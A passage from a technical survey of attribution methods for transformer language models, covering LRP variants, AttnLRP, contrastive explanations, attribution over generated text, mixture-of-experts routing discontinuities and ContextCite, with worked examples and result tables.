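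Gradient × input loses almost all relevance at the two usual normalisation layers. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, and LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A little relevance remains because both add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. For LayerNorm, Ali and colleagues show that the remaining fraction is 1 − Var/(Var + ε), which is about one millionth when the variance is 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶.

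Skip connections carry signals past many of these layers, so the scores for a whole transformer need not cancel out, but their total has no fixed relation to the output. Ali and colleagues compared gradient×input totals with outputs for two transformers, one that classified film-review sentences and one that recognised handwritten digits. For the digits, the totals were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

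Softmax poses a different problem because it outputs 1/N for each of its N inputs even when they are all zero. Part of its output therefore comes from no input, but a rule that strictly conserves relevance must still attribute that part to the inputs. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) report in *AttnLRP* that most such rules can become numerically unstable.

### From ranking heads to scoring tokens

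An early use of LRP in transformers avoided part of the problem by stopping before the input. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) passed relevance down only as far as the layer they were studying and measured how much each head received, to find out which heads matter. They concluded that a few specialised heads contribute most to the model's performance and that the rest can be removed.

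Many researchers started from attention rollout to score tokens. This 2020 method multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. If position 3 gives half its attention to position 2 in the second layer, and position 2 gives half its attention to position 1 in the first, this route adds a quarter to the score of position 1. Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and produces the same map for every class.

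Chefer, Gur and Wolf made rollout depend on the class in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021). They computed an LRP-style relevance R for each attention weight, multiplied it by the gradient of the target score, set negative products to zero and averaged over the heads. Adding the identity matrix I accounts for the skip connection:

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

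The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Multiplying the matrices Ā of all the layers gives the token scores. In a second paper that year, they replaced R with the attention weight, which improved results for layers that connect two sequences.

Achtibat and colleagues object that the first version approximates a squared relevance rather than a share of the output, and that the second can't show evidence against a prediction. Both versions can therefore rank tokens but don't divide the target score among them. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) uses the same rollout but first masks out the relevance of heads it classifies as unimportant.

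### Treating attention weights and scale as constants

Ali and colleagues restored conservation with a simplification. They treat the attention weights as constants when computing the explanation, although the model computed them from the input. A head is then an ordinary weighted sum, and the basic LRP rule applies:

R(vᵢ) = Σⱼ (aᵢⱼvᵢ / oⱼ) · R(oⱼ)

The values receive all the relevance and the queries and keys receive none, just as the gate received none under the earlier LSTM rule. The divisor in normalisation layers is also treated as a constant. For the vector (3, 4) above, this changes the scores from 0.48 and −0.48 to 1.2 and 0.8, which add up to the target score of 2.

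A programmer can implement both rules by blocking gradients through the attention weights and the divisors, then running gradient×input as usual. This takes 0.012 seconds per film-review sentence, compared with 0.017 for ordinary gradient×input, because it skips part of the backward pass.

To test the scores, Ali and colleagues replaced every token of a text with a marker for an unknown word, then restored the tokens in order of relevance. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better.

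| Method | Film sentences | Film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.554 |
| Chefer and colleagues, second version | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.675 |
| Gradient×input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| Constant divisors only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

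The combined rules did best on all nine datasets, which also included molecules and digits. Most of the improvement in the table comes from the normalisation rule, and the attention rule alone made the result slightly worse on film reviews. The attention rule helped more in a second test, which removed the least relevant tokens first and measured the squared change in the logits. On film sentences, this change fell from 2.10 for gradient×input to 1.78 with the normalisation rule alone and 1.56 with both rules. The models were modest by later standards, and the one for film sentences was 81.3% accurate.

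Ali and colleagues also used their method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small transformer trained to classify film reviews. They attributed the difference between its positive and negative outputs to the input words, then collected the relevance scores of people's names. Male and female names had similar distributions overall. The names that pushed most strongly towards a positive rating included "lee", "barry" and "coen", while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" pushed towards a negative one. Swapping names within the same sentences would test more directly whether the model treats them differently.

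### Splitting relevance between the factors

The 2022 rules treat attention weights as constants, so their scores don't show why a head attended to a token. In the toy head, setting the query to zero would make both weights 0.5 and lower the output from 3 to 2, yet the rules give the query a score of zero.

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, instead divides the relevance of a product equally among its factors. This equals the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, since removing any factor makes the product zero. Applied to one position's output, with p numbering the entries of a value vector, the rule gives each attention weight

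R(aᵢ) = Σₚ (aᵢvᵢₚ / 2oₚ) · R(oₚ)

The values get the other half. Relevance then has to pass from the weights through the softmax to the logits, and for this step Achtibat and colleagues use a Taylor expansion at the actual input:

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σₖ R(aₖ))

Each logit is a sum of products of query and key entries, so the product rule splits its relevance equally between query and key. For normalisation, a Taylor expansion around zero recovers the rule of Ali and colleagues.

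In the toy head, A's value and A's attention weight each receive a relevance of 1.5. The softmax rule passes on only 0.4 of the weight's 1.5, with 0.2 going to the key and 0.2 to the query.

| Rule | Token A | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 3.8 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Constant attention weights (2022) | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The missing 1.1 goes to a hidden bias in the softmax, so the input scores no longer add up to the output. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that softmax outputs 1/N when its N inputs are all zero, and they consider the relevance absorbed rather than lost.

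Shifting all the logits by a constant also changes the relevance that the softmax rule assigns them. Adding 1 to both logits leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the logits' relevance changes from 0.4 and 0 to 0.8 and −0.4.

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP by deleting tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. The table gives the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output, which is larger for a better ranking. The language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, classified film reviews and predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles. The vision transformer cuts a photograph into patches and treats them as tokens.

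| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 1.31 |
| Chefer and colleagues, second version | 1.61 | 9.79 | 2.60 |
| 2022 rules | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 |

AttnLRP has a clear lead on text, but nearly all of its lead on photographs comes from the γ rule, which Achtibat and colleagues also substituted for the basic rule in the vision transformer's linear layers. The γ rule reduces noise by increasing each positive weight w to (1 + γ)w. With the same rule, the 2022 method scored 6.06, almost as high as AttnLRP.

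AttnLRP had its largest advantage when Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, answered questions about a paragraph. The highest-scored token was inside the marked answer for 96% of questions with AttnLRP, compared with 50% under the 2022 rules. On Flan-T5, which has only standard attention layers, the figures were 94% and 91%. The two methods differ in more places on Mixtral, because its feed-forward networks multiply signals together and it uses another softmax to choose between experts. This test assumes that the model relies only on the marked answer, so it partly measures plausibility.

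### A modified gradient×input

AttnLRP looks very different from a gradient method, but Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, proved that gradient×input can compute it after a few changes to the forward pass. Each change leaves the outputs as they were and alters only the gradients. Square brackets mark quantities that the software treats as constants:

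- A product ab becomes ½ab + [½ab], which halves the gradient for each factor.
- An activation function g(z) becomes z · [g(z)/z], so relevance passes through it unchanged.
- A normalisation layer divides by [its usual divisor].
- Softmax stays as it is, because AttnLRP's rule for it is already gradient×input.

The second line replaces a slope with a ratio, a substitution that Ancona and colleagues had found in older LRP rules. This version also needs no ε to stabilise a denominator, since the gradient calculation doesn't divide by the output. It ran 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast as the original AttnLRP program on BERT, and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

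Arras and colleagues then tested the methods on grammar, where the right answer is easier to defend than in sentiment analysis. After "The author of the letters", the verb must agree with "author", although "letters" is closer. They took about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences with at least one such distracting noun and used the methods to explain the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens, counting only those where the model chose the correct verb form.

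| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |
| Gradient×input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| 2022 rules | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7 | 69.0 |

ALTI-Logit (2023) also holds the attention weights constant, but it traces contributions only through attention and keeps the output of each feed-forward network as a separate term. It did best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP did best on Llama and tied with the plain gradient on BERT. The same methods did best on larger models from the GPT-2 and Llama families.

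Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking depends on the model family. Llama's feed-forward networks contain products, as Mixtral's do, which might favour AttnLRP. But the better of the two LRP methods also differs between BERT and GPT-2, which have no such products. A method's good result on one family is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

### Leave-one-out and deletion disagree

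You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found a simple flaw in the equal split. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can compute it in two ways:

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first calculation, x₃ gets half of 24, and x₁ and x₂ share the other half. In the second, x₁ gets half, and x₂ and x₃ share the rest. The two calculations compute the same function but give different attributions, so the rule violates implementation invariance. Splitting the 24 equally among all three factors would give each 8, but the rule handles one multiplication at a time.

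The same thing happens in a small attention network without softmax, where the order of multiplying queries, keys and values doesn't affect the output. You et al. computed attributions for handwritten digits using both orders and the same weights. AttnLRP's two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and neither had a correlation above 0.08 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both orders, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so passing the invariance test didn't make them a good approximation. Softmax prevents this regrouping in a standard transformer, so the experiment shows a flaw in the rule but not how much it matters in practice.

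For ordinary attention, You and colleagues compared the methods on BERT using two measures. The first is the correlation of the scores with leave-one-out. The second is the average gap between two deletion curves, one for removing the least relevant tokens first and one for removing the most relevant first.

| Method | Film sentences: correlation | Film sentences: gap | Film reviews: correlation | Film reviews: gap |
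|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 2022 rules | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On film sentences, the 2022 rules correlate much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger deletion gap. On film reviews, the two methods correlate almost equally with leave-one-out, and the 2022 rules have the larger deletion gap. The deletion results therefore don't consistently favour AttnLRP on BERT, unlike on Llama 2.

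Leave-one-out removes one token at a time, so it can miss evidence that several tokens share, such as "superb" and "brilliant" in the same review. A deletion curve removes many tokens in turn, so a method can score well by ranking both words highly. The curve also depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the correlation depends on their sizes. These differences help explain why leave-one-out itself had a gap of only 3.14 on film reviews, less than half that of either LRP method. The deletion curves for those reviews also removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out removed single tokens.

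You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's poor match with leave-one-out to its softmax rule. If all the logits are large and similar, the attention weights are nearly even, and the gradient shows little of what would happen if one token were removed. To locate the error, they replaced AttnLRP with the 2022 attention rule in some of BERT's 12 layers. Switching only layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation with leave-one-out on film sentences from 0.22 to 0.55, while switching only layers 1 to 6 raised it to 0.29. Switching every layer gave 0.52.

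The mixture that used the 2022 rule in layers 3 to 12 had a deletion gap of 0.95, better than either pure method. Extending the rule to the first two layers lowered the gap to 0.79. This drop is much larger than the 0.04 difference between the pure methods, which suggests caution about small differences in the gap.

### Positions and new architectures

All these rules capture the relevance of words better than that of word order. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution the missing ingredient in explanations of transformers. Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding, and Ali and colleagues scored the sum of the two. If the embedding is (1, 0), the position vector is (0.5, 2) and the gradient is (2, −1), gradient×input gives the token a score of 1, which combines 2 for the word and −1 for its position. Llama models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle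 that depends on position. The rules above treat this rotation as a linear layer with fixed weights, so position gets no relevance.

In practice, every new architecture also seems to need its own LRP program. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) attached rules to basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of to whole layers. Deep learning software already records these operations as a graph for computing gradients, but the graph sometimes lacks values that LRP needs. For example, the gradient of a + b doesn't depend on a or b, so the software doesn't store them, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. Their program, DynamicLRP, leaves a placeholder, continues down the graph until it can reconstruct the missing values, and then completes the postponed step.

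With rules for 47 types of operation, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and sound. This shows that the program can run on these models, but not that its scores are faithful. For sums, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute size. Bach and colleagues had warned against this division because it hides negative contributions.

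DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP on a vision transformer, where each method had an area of 1.46 between its deletion curves. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but needed 1.6 GB of memory, compared with 0.96 GB. In this test, DynamicLRP skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the values, as the 2022 rules do. This result and the 6.06 and 6.19 that Achtibat and colleagues measured suggest that the softmax rule adds little for photographs.

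*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) made the division of relevance adjustable. The method starts with the target token's column in the model's final matrix, carries this vector backwards through the layers, and takes its dot product with each input embedding. By default, a head's value path gets a weight of ½, and its query and key paths get ¼ each. AttnLRP uses the same weights, and the method also borrows AttnLRP's softmax rule, so the two should give very similar scores by default.

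The main comparisons include no LRP method, so it is hard to tell how much is new. Jantsch and colleagues ran two tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, removing the highest-scored tokens in one and keeping only those tokens in the other. They then subtracted the area under the probability curve for the removal test from the area under the curve for the other test.

| Method | Factual completions | Questions on a paragraph | Film reviews |
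|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weights | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The lead was large when evidence was spread over a whole review, but average attention weights did nearly as well on questions about a paragraph.

Jantsch and colleagues also measured how closely the method conserves relevance. The softmax bias absorbed about 2.3% of the relevance in each layer, which would add up to roughly 74% over this model's 32 layers. The normalised gap between the sum of the scores and the target logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient×input. A method can therefore rank tokens well while leaving most of the logit unassigned.

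Varying the shares gives some evidence on whether to hold attention weights constant, which corresponds to sending all the relevance through the value path, as in the 2022 attention rule. On the factual completions, token scores were most faithful when the value path received between 50% and 70% of the relevance. This range includes AttnLRP's equal split but not the 100% share of the 2022 rule. However, the experiment also changed the shares inside the feed-forward networks.

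## 2020–2026: What is being explained when a model writes text

A relevance or gradient map of a transformer explains one prediction, but a model makes a new prediction for every token it writes. The input to each prediction includes the text generated so far, so attribution is split between that text and the prompt. Which input tokens led to the next token is therefore a different question from how the prompt led to the whole answer, whereas for an image classifier the two questions are the same.

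### Source and prefix in translation

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how far a translation model relies on the source sentence and how far on its own prefix. They chose LRP because conservation turns its scores into shares. If the relevance of each prediction adds up to 1, then at every step t

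R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1

For example, if three source tokens get 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and two prefix tokens get 0.25 and 0.15, the source share is 60%. At the first step there is no prefix, so the source share is 100%.

In English–French transformers, the source share fell as the translation grew longer, with a large drop at the end-of-sentence token. Voita and colleagues suggest that as the prefix grows, it becomes clearer which source words to use, and keeping the sentence fluent takes more attention to the prefix. The source share also dropped when they replaced the prefix with the start of an unrelated sentence, even a single token of it.

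This bears on hallucinations, which in translation are fluent sentences that have little to do with the source. One suspected cause is exposure bias. During training the model sees only correct prefixes, but in use it must continue its own, which may contain mistakes. Voita and colleagues tried two remedies: training the model on whole translations it generates itself, and replacing 10% of the prefix tokens with random ones during training. Both raised the source share, as expected if exposure bias is a cause. Training on more data also raised it.

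The comparisons between models are more convincing than the shares themselves. Voita and colleagues used the positive-only rule partly on grounds of plausibility, because heat maps that included negative contributions did not look reasonable to them.

In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) found a similar pattern in 7-billion-parameter language models given five example translations in the prompt. They used ALTI, which tracks how much each token's vector contributes to the others from layer to layer. The prefix contributed more as it grew, and the source contributed less near the end.

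They also tested whether a low source contribution indicates a hallucination. Their measure is the chance that a hallucination has a lower source contribution than a normal translation, so guessing gives 50%. For Tower, a model adapted to translation, it was 97.3% from German to English and 88.7% from English to Russian. For Llama 2, it was only 52.3% from English to Russian. Tower's hallucinations, unlike Llama 2's, were usually exact copies of an example in the prompt, so the test mainly detects copying.

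Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, measured when the generated text overtakes the prompt in attribution as a model writes free-form answers to questions. They computed activation times gradient for features inside Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and summed the absolute scores by token position. The prompt had the larger share at first, but the two were about equal near the 25th generated token, and by the 30th the split was about 45% for the prompt and 55% for the generated text. Some of this shift is due to length, because the prompts were single questions and the generated text was probably longer than the prompt by the 30th token.

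### Why this word and not that one

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and the choice combines several decisions, such as the part of speech, the tense and the meaning. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separate these decisions by explaining why the model preferred one token to a particular alternative, called the foil. The target score is the difference between the model's outputs for the two tokens. For gradient×input, the score of token i is

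Sᵢ = xᵢ · ∇ᵢ(q(target) − q(foil))

Their example is GPT-2's continuation of "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary maps usually give the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". That doesn't explain why the verb was "barking". With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stands out, and with "walking" as the foil, "stop" does. The following invented scores show how the subtraction works:

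| Token | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| from | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A contrast also removes the arbitrary choice between explaining logits and explaining log-probabilities. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. Adding the same function to every logit can completely change an ordinary logit map, but it has no effect on a contrastive one because it cancels in the subtraction.

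Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "themselves" and "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". An earlier word, here "teenagers", determines which version is grammatical. On GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive maps generally ranked that earlier word higher than ordinary maps did, and the advantage tended to grow when the word was farther from the prediction. Ordinary maps did not always beat random scores.

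The test assumes that the model relies on the same word a grammarian would point to. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) dropped two groups of sentences because this assumption may not hold for them. In "Many people have", the model could choose "have" based on either "many" or "people". On the remaining sentences, their method ALTI-Logit identified the expected word better than contrastive gradients or leave-one-out did.

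Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. GPT-2 was wrong about the true next word in half of the examples. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

| Map shown | All examples | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38 | 74.50 | 48.25 |
| Gradient×input | 64.00 | 78.25 | 49.75 |
| Contrastive gradient×input | 65.62 | 79.00 | 52.25 |
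| Leave-one-out | 63.12 | 79.00 | 47.25 |
| Contrastive leave-one-out | 64.62 | 77.00 | 52.25 |

The contrastive versions did significantly better, but only by about 1.5 percentage points. When GPT-2 was wrong, people's accuracy was close to chance with every map.

For classifiers with few classes, a contrastive explanation may add nothing. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) found that contrastive and ordinary LRP maps agreed almost perfectly (0.99) for positive and negative film reviews. With only two classes, evidence for one is already evidence against the other. The two kinds of map also barely differed for five medical occupations, so the benefit of contrast probably depends on having many alternatives that share most of their evidence, as candidate next words do.

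Choosing a foil is easy in a grammar test but much harder for a real mistake. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers from small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. For each answer, they looked for the first token at which it went wrong and a replacement that led the model back to a correct answer, and they required a logit difference of more than 1 between the two tokens. Only 17% of failures on agent tasks met these conditions, along with about 20% on both coding and instruction following, and 41% in mathematics.

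In one usable case, the prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where " and" would have worked. AttnLRP should have given the word "commas" a negative score, since it counts against writing one, but the score was negative only in a larger model, where it was clearly so. On three of the benchmarks, Tan and colleagues could recognise a cause from input maps alone in most of the usable cases. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained, such as a wrong digit in an approximation of 1.0175²⁰. An input map can show that the model read the right numbers, but not how it miscalculated.

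### The Attribution Contract

Choosing a foil settles which score to explain, but not which tokens may receive attribution. Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone has specified five things, which together he calls an Attribution Contract:

- the score, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what stays fixed while the method computes the attribution
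- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole answer
- the process by which the model generates text
- the features that can receive attribution

His example is a model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." Three questions about this translation lead to three different contracts.

| Question | Output | Held fixed | Can receive attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tokens helped predict "noir"? | "noir" | nothing | prompt and prefix |
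| Which prompt tokens explain "noir", given the prefix? | "noir" | "Le chien est" | prompt |
| Which prompt tokens explain the whole translation? | all of it | all of it | prompt |

The two contracts produce different integrated gradients (IG) maps, and neither is wrong. Under the first, IG concentrates on "Le chien est", since those words strongly suggest what can come next. Under the second, the model still reads this prefix, but IG holds it fixed and fades only the prompt, so the attribution concentrates on "black".

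For the third contract, the score is the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Because IG is linear, each prompt token's attribution is also a sum, with one term per generated token. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this kind of score and leaves out punctuation and formatting tokens to reduce noise.

All three contracts assume left-to-right generation. A masked-diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over several rounds, so it has no prefix in the usual sense. One could ask which round determined "noir".

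### Mistaking the prefix for the prompt

Nguyen measured how much attribution the prefix receives in practice. OLMoE-1B-7B answered his 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each, and he applied IG to the logit of every generated token. The absolute attribution divided as follows:

| Part of the input | Share |
|---|---|
| Template tokens, which mark where each message begins and ends | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
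| Question | 25% |
| System prompt (general instructions) | 10% |

The prefix received more attribution than the question even though it was short, averaging only 7.5 tokens over the steps of a 16-token answer. Its share would probably be larger in longer answers, as the results of Cho and colleagues suggest.

Such a map shows only which tokens helped predict the next one. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from it that the question mattered less than the model's own words. He imagines a developer who finds an invented fact in a summary and computes a map for the invented word. Most of the attribution falls on the words just before it and little on the source document, so the developer wrongly concludes that the document played no part. To find out which part of the document led to the error, the developer needs a map restricted to the document,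 and the two maps can lead to different repairs.

An attribution map restricted to the prompt still misses some of the prompt's influence. Suppose a prompt asks for the letter A twice, and the model produces the second A only by copying the first. With the first A held fixed, the prompt gets no attribution for the second, even though asking for B would have changed both letters. Attribution for the whole answer does credit the prompt for the first letter. Some later methods try to trace the indirect influence back through the generated tokens.

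Holding the prefix fixed also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63, and on average they shared 56% of their top five tokens. With gradient×input the order could not have changed, because the gradient at the actual input is the same in both cases. IG, however, follows a different path when the prefix doesn't fade. Take

f = ap² + 0.5b

where a and b are prompt features, p is the prefix, and all three go from 0 to 1. If everything fades together, a gets ⅓ and b gets ½. If p stays at 1, a gets 1 and b still gets ½, so the order reverses.

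### The first token

The largest share in Nguyen's experiment went to template tokens, and much of that went to the marker that opens the text. This marker carries no information about the question, but many attention heads put most of their weight on it, a pattern known as an attention sink. A head's weights must sum to 1, so even a head with nothing useful to add has to put its weight somewhere. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) explains sinks as a way to avoid mixing the tokens' vectors too much.

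Removing the marker may not solve the problem. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the marker with the sixteenth token. A sink still formed at the marker in its new position, and another formed at the first position, regardless of which token was there.

Many researchers leave such tokens out. Tan and colleagues exclude them when they scale their heat maps. *ADAG* (2026), a method for describing the internal workings of language models, excludes the opening marker because it received most of the attribution for neurons in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Excluding these tokens is reasonable when comparing words, but it changes the shares of attribution. Without the template tokens, the prefix's share in Nguyen's experiment rises from 29% to 45%, so a reported percentage is hard to interpret unless the paper states what it excluded.

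Nguyen's all-zero baseline may also affect these shares. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that masked-diffusion models, like BERT, have a trained mask token that can serve as the baseline instead.

### Three scores for the same token

The disagreement between rankings for the logit, the log-probability and the probability, described in the first section, comes from the same experiment. It extends to the most important prompt tokens:

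| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Shared among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

About half of the five most important tokens therefore depend on a setting that many readers would consider a technical detail. Some of the disagreement may come from numerical error, because IG was inaccurate on this model.

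### When the routing jumps

The inaccuracy comes mainly from OLMoE's switching between subnetworks, called experts. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts for each token and uses only the k with the highest scores. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, write the output of such a layer as

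f(x) = Σᵢ Gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ is the output of expert i and Gᵢ is its weight, which is zero for experts outside the top k. The output changes smoothly as long as the same experts stay selected. When the scores of the last selected expert and the first rejected one cross, one replaces the other. Their scores are equal at that point, so the new expert takes over the old one's weight, and the output jumps by that weight times the difference between the two experts' outputs.

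The gradients miss this jump. Suppose expert A outputs x, expert B outputs x + 1, and the router switches from A to B at x = 0.5. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the switch, so IG gives x a score of 1, half of the total change, no matter how many steps it uses.

If the router has to use B along the whole path, the output goes from 1 to 2 and the score of 1 is complete. But the output at the baseline is now 1 instead of 0, so freezing the routing has restored completeness by changing the function that IG explains.

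Nguyen compared the two versions on 60 of his questions. The frozen router kept the experts it had chosen for the real input, though their weights could still change. Its median completeness gap fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. With recomputed routing, the median gap rose from 56% at 20 steps to 121% at 50, then fell to 47%. Freezing reduced the gap on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200.

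The same program was almost exact on a linear model, which makes a programming error unlikely. Short trials on two other mixture-of-experts models gave similar results. On a masked-diffusion model with no such switches on the path, the gap generally shrank with more steps, to 13% at 2,048. However, that model differs from OLMoE in many other ways.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the switches are responsible in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026). They replaced experts in two larger models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma4, and used first and second derivatives to predict how the difference between two answers' logits would change. On Qwen3.6, the average error was 0.0553. When they prevented later layers from switching experts, the error fell to 0.00025, while the replacements kept 91% of their usual effect. Using 20 derivative samples instead of 5 made almost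 no difference.

Including an estimate of the switches in the prediction cut the error by about 60% on Qwen3.6, but the calculation currently takes more compute than running the altered model directly.

Another approach would be to attribute each jump to the features that caused it. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) describes an extension of IG that does this for decision trees. A tree's threshold usually tests a single feature, so the whole jump can be attributed to that feature. It is much less clear how to attribute a jump caused by a router, because the router's score depends on every number in a token's vector, and that vector already contains information from earlier tokens.

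Despite the gap, the rankings that passed Nguyen's deletion test also beat random ones for 78% of generated tokens when he restored the highest-scored tokens first. The size of the gap was only weakly related to the results of the two tests, with correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for restoration. A random ranking is a low standard, though, and all of this comes from one attribution method and at most 120 questions with short answers. (The gap also takes IG outside the conditions of the impossibility theorem, which is no evidence that its scores are reliable.)

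Nguyen adds that a deletion test has to match what the map explains. If a map covers only the prompt, the test should alter only the prompt, keep the original answer and measure how that answer's probability changes. If the model writes a new answer instead, the tokens it has already written also affect the result, so the test no longer isolates the effect of the prompt.

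## 2022–2026: Methods built for generated text, and how they are tested

The simplest way to explain a generated text is to treat the choice of each token as a separate classification. Two open-source libraries automate this. Inseq, released in 2023, is built for models that generate sequences, and Captum is a more general library for PyTorch. The model writes its answer, then the library feeds the prompt and the finished answer back in and runs a method such as gradient×input or IG once per generated token. This gives a table with a row for every generated token and a column for every token that came before it. A 200-token answer to a 500-token prompt produces 119,900 scores.

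In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed several of these methods in Inseq on a task where Llama 3.1 8B labels film reviews with a single word. The last column assumes that each token of a longer answer takes as long to attribute as that one word.

| Method | Seconds per review | 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|
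| Gradient×input | 0.63 | 2 minutes |
| IG, 16 steps | 6.45 | 22 minutes |
| ReAGent (swaps in words suggested by another model) | 17.5 | 58 minutes |
| Value zeroing (blanks one token's value vector at a time) | 45.2 | 2.5 hours |

The real times would be somewhat longer, because the input grows with every step.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do without gradients. They explain an answer by the documents the model was given to read, usually split into sentences:

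1. Delete a random selection of the sentences, each with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model on the remaining text and record the probability p of the original answer.
3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Repeat this for a few dozen selections, and fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.

Each sentence's score is its weight in the fitted model. The answer is already written, so one run gives the probabilities of all its tokens, and a longer answer doesn't need more runs.

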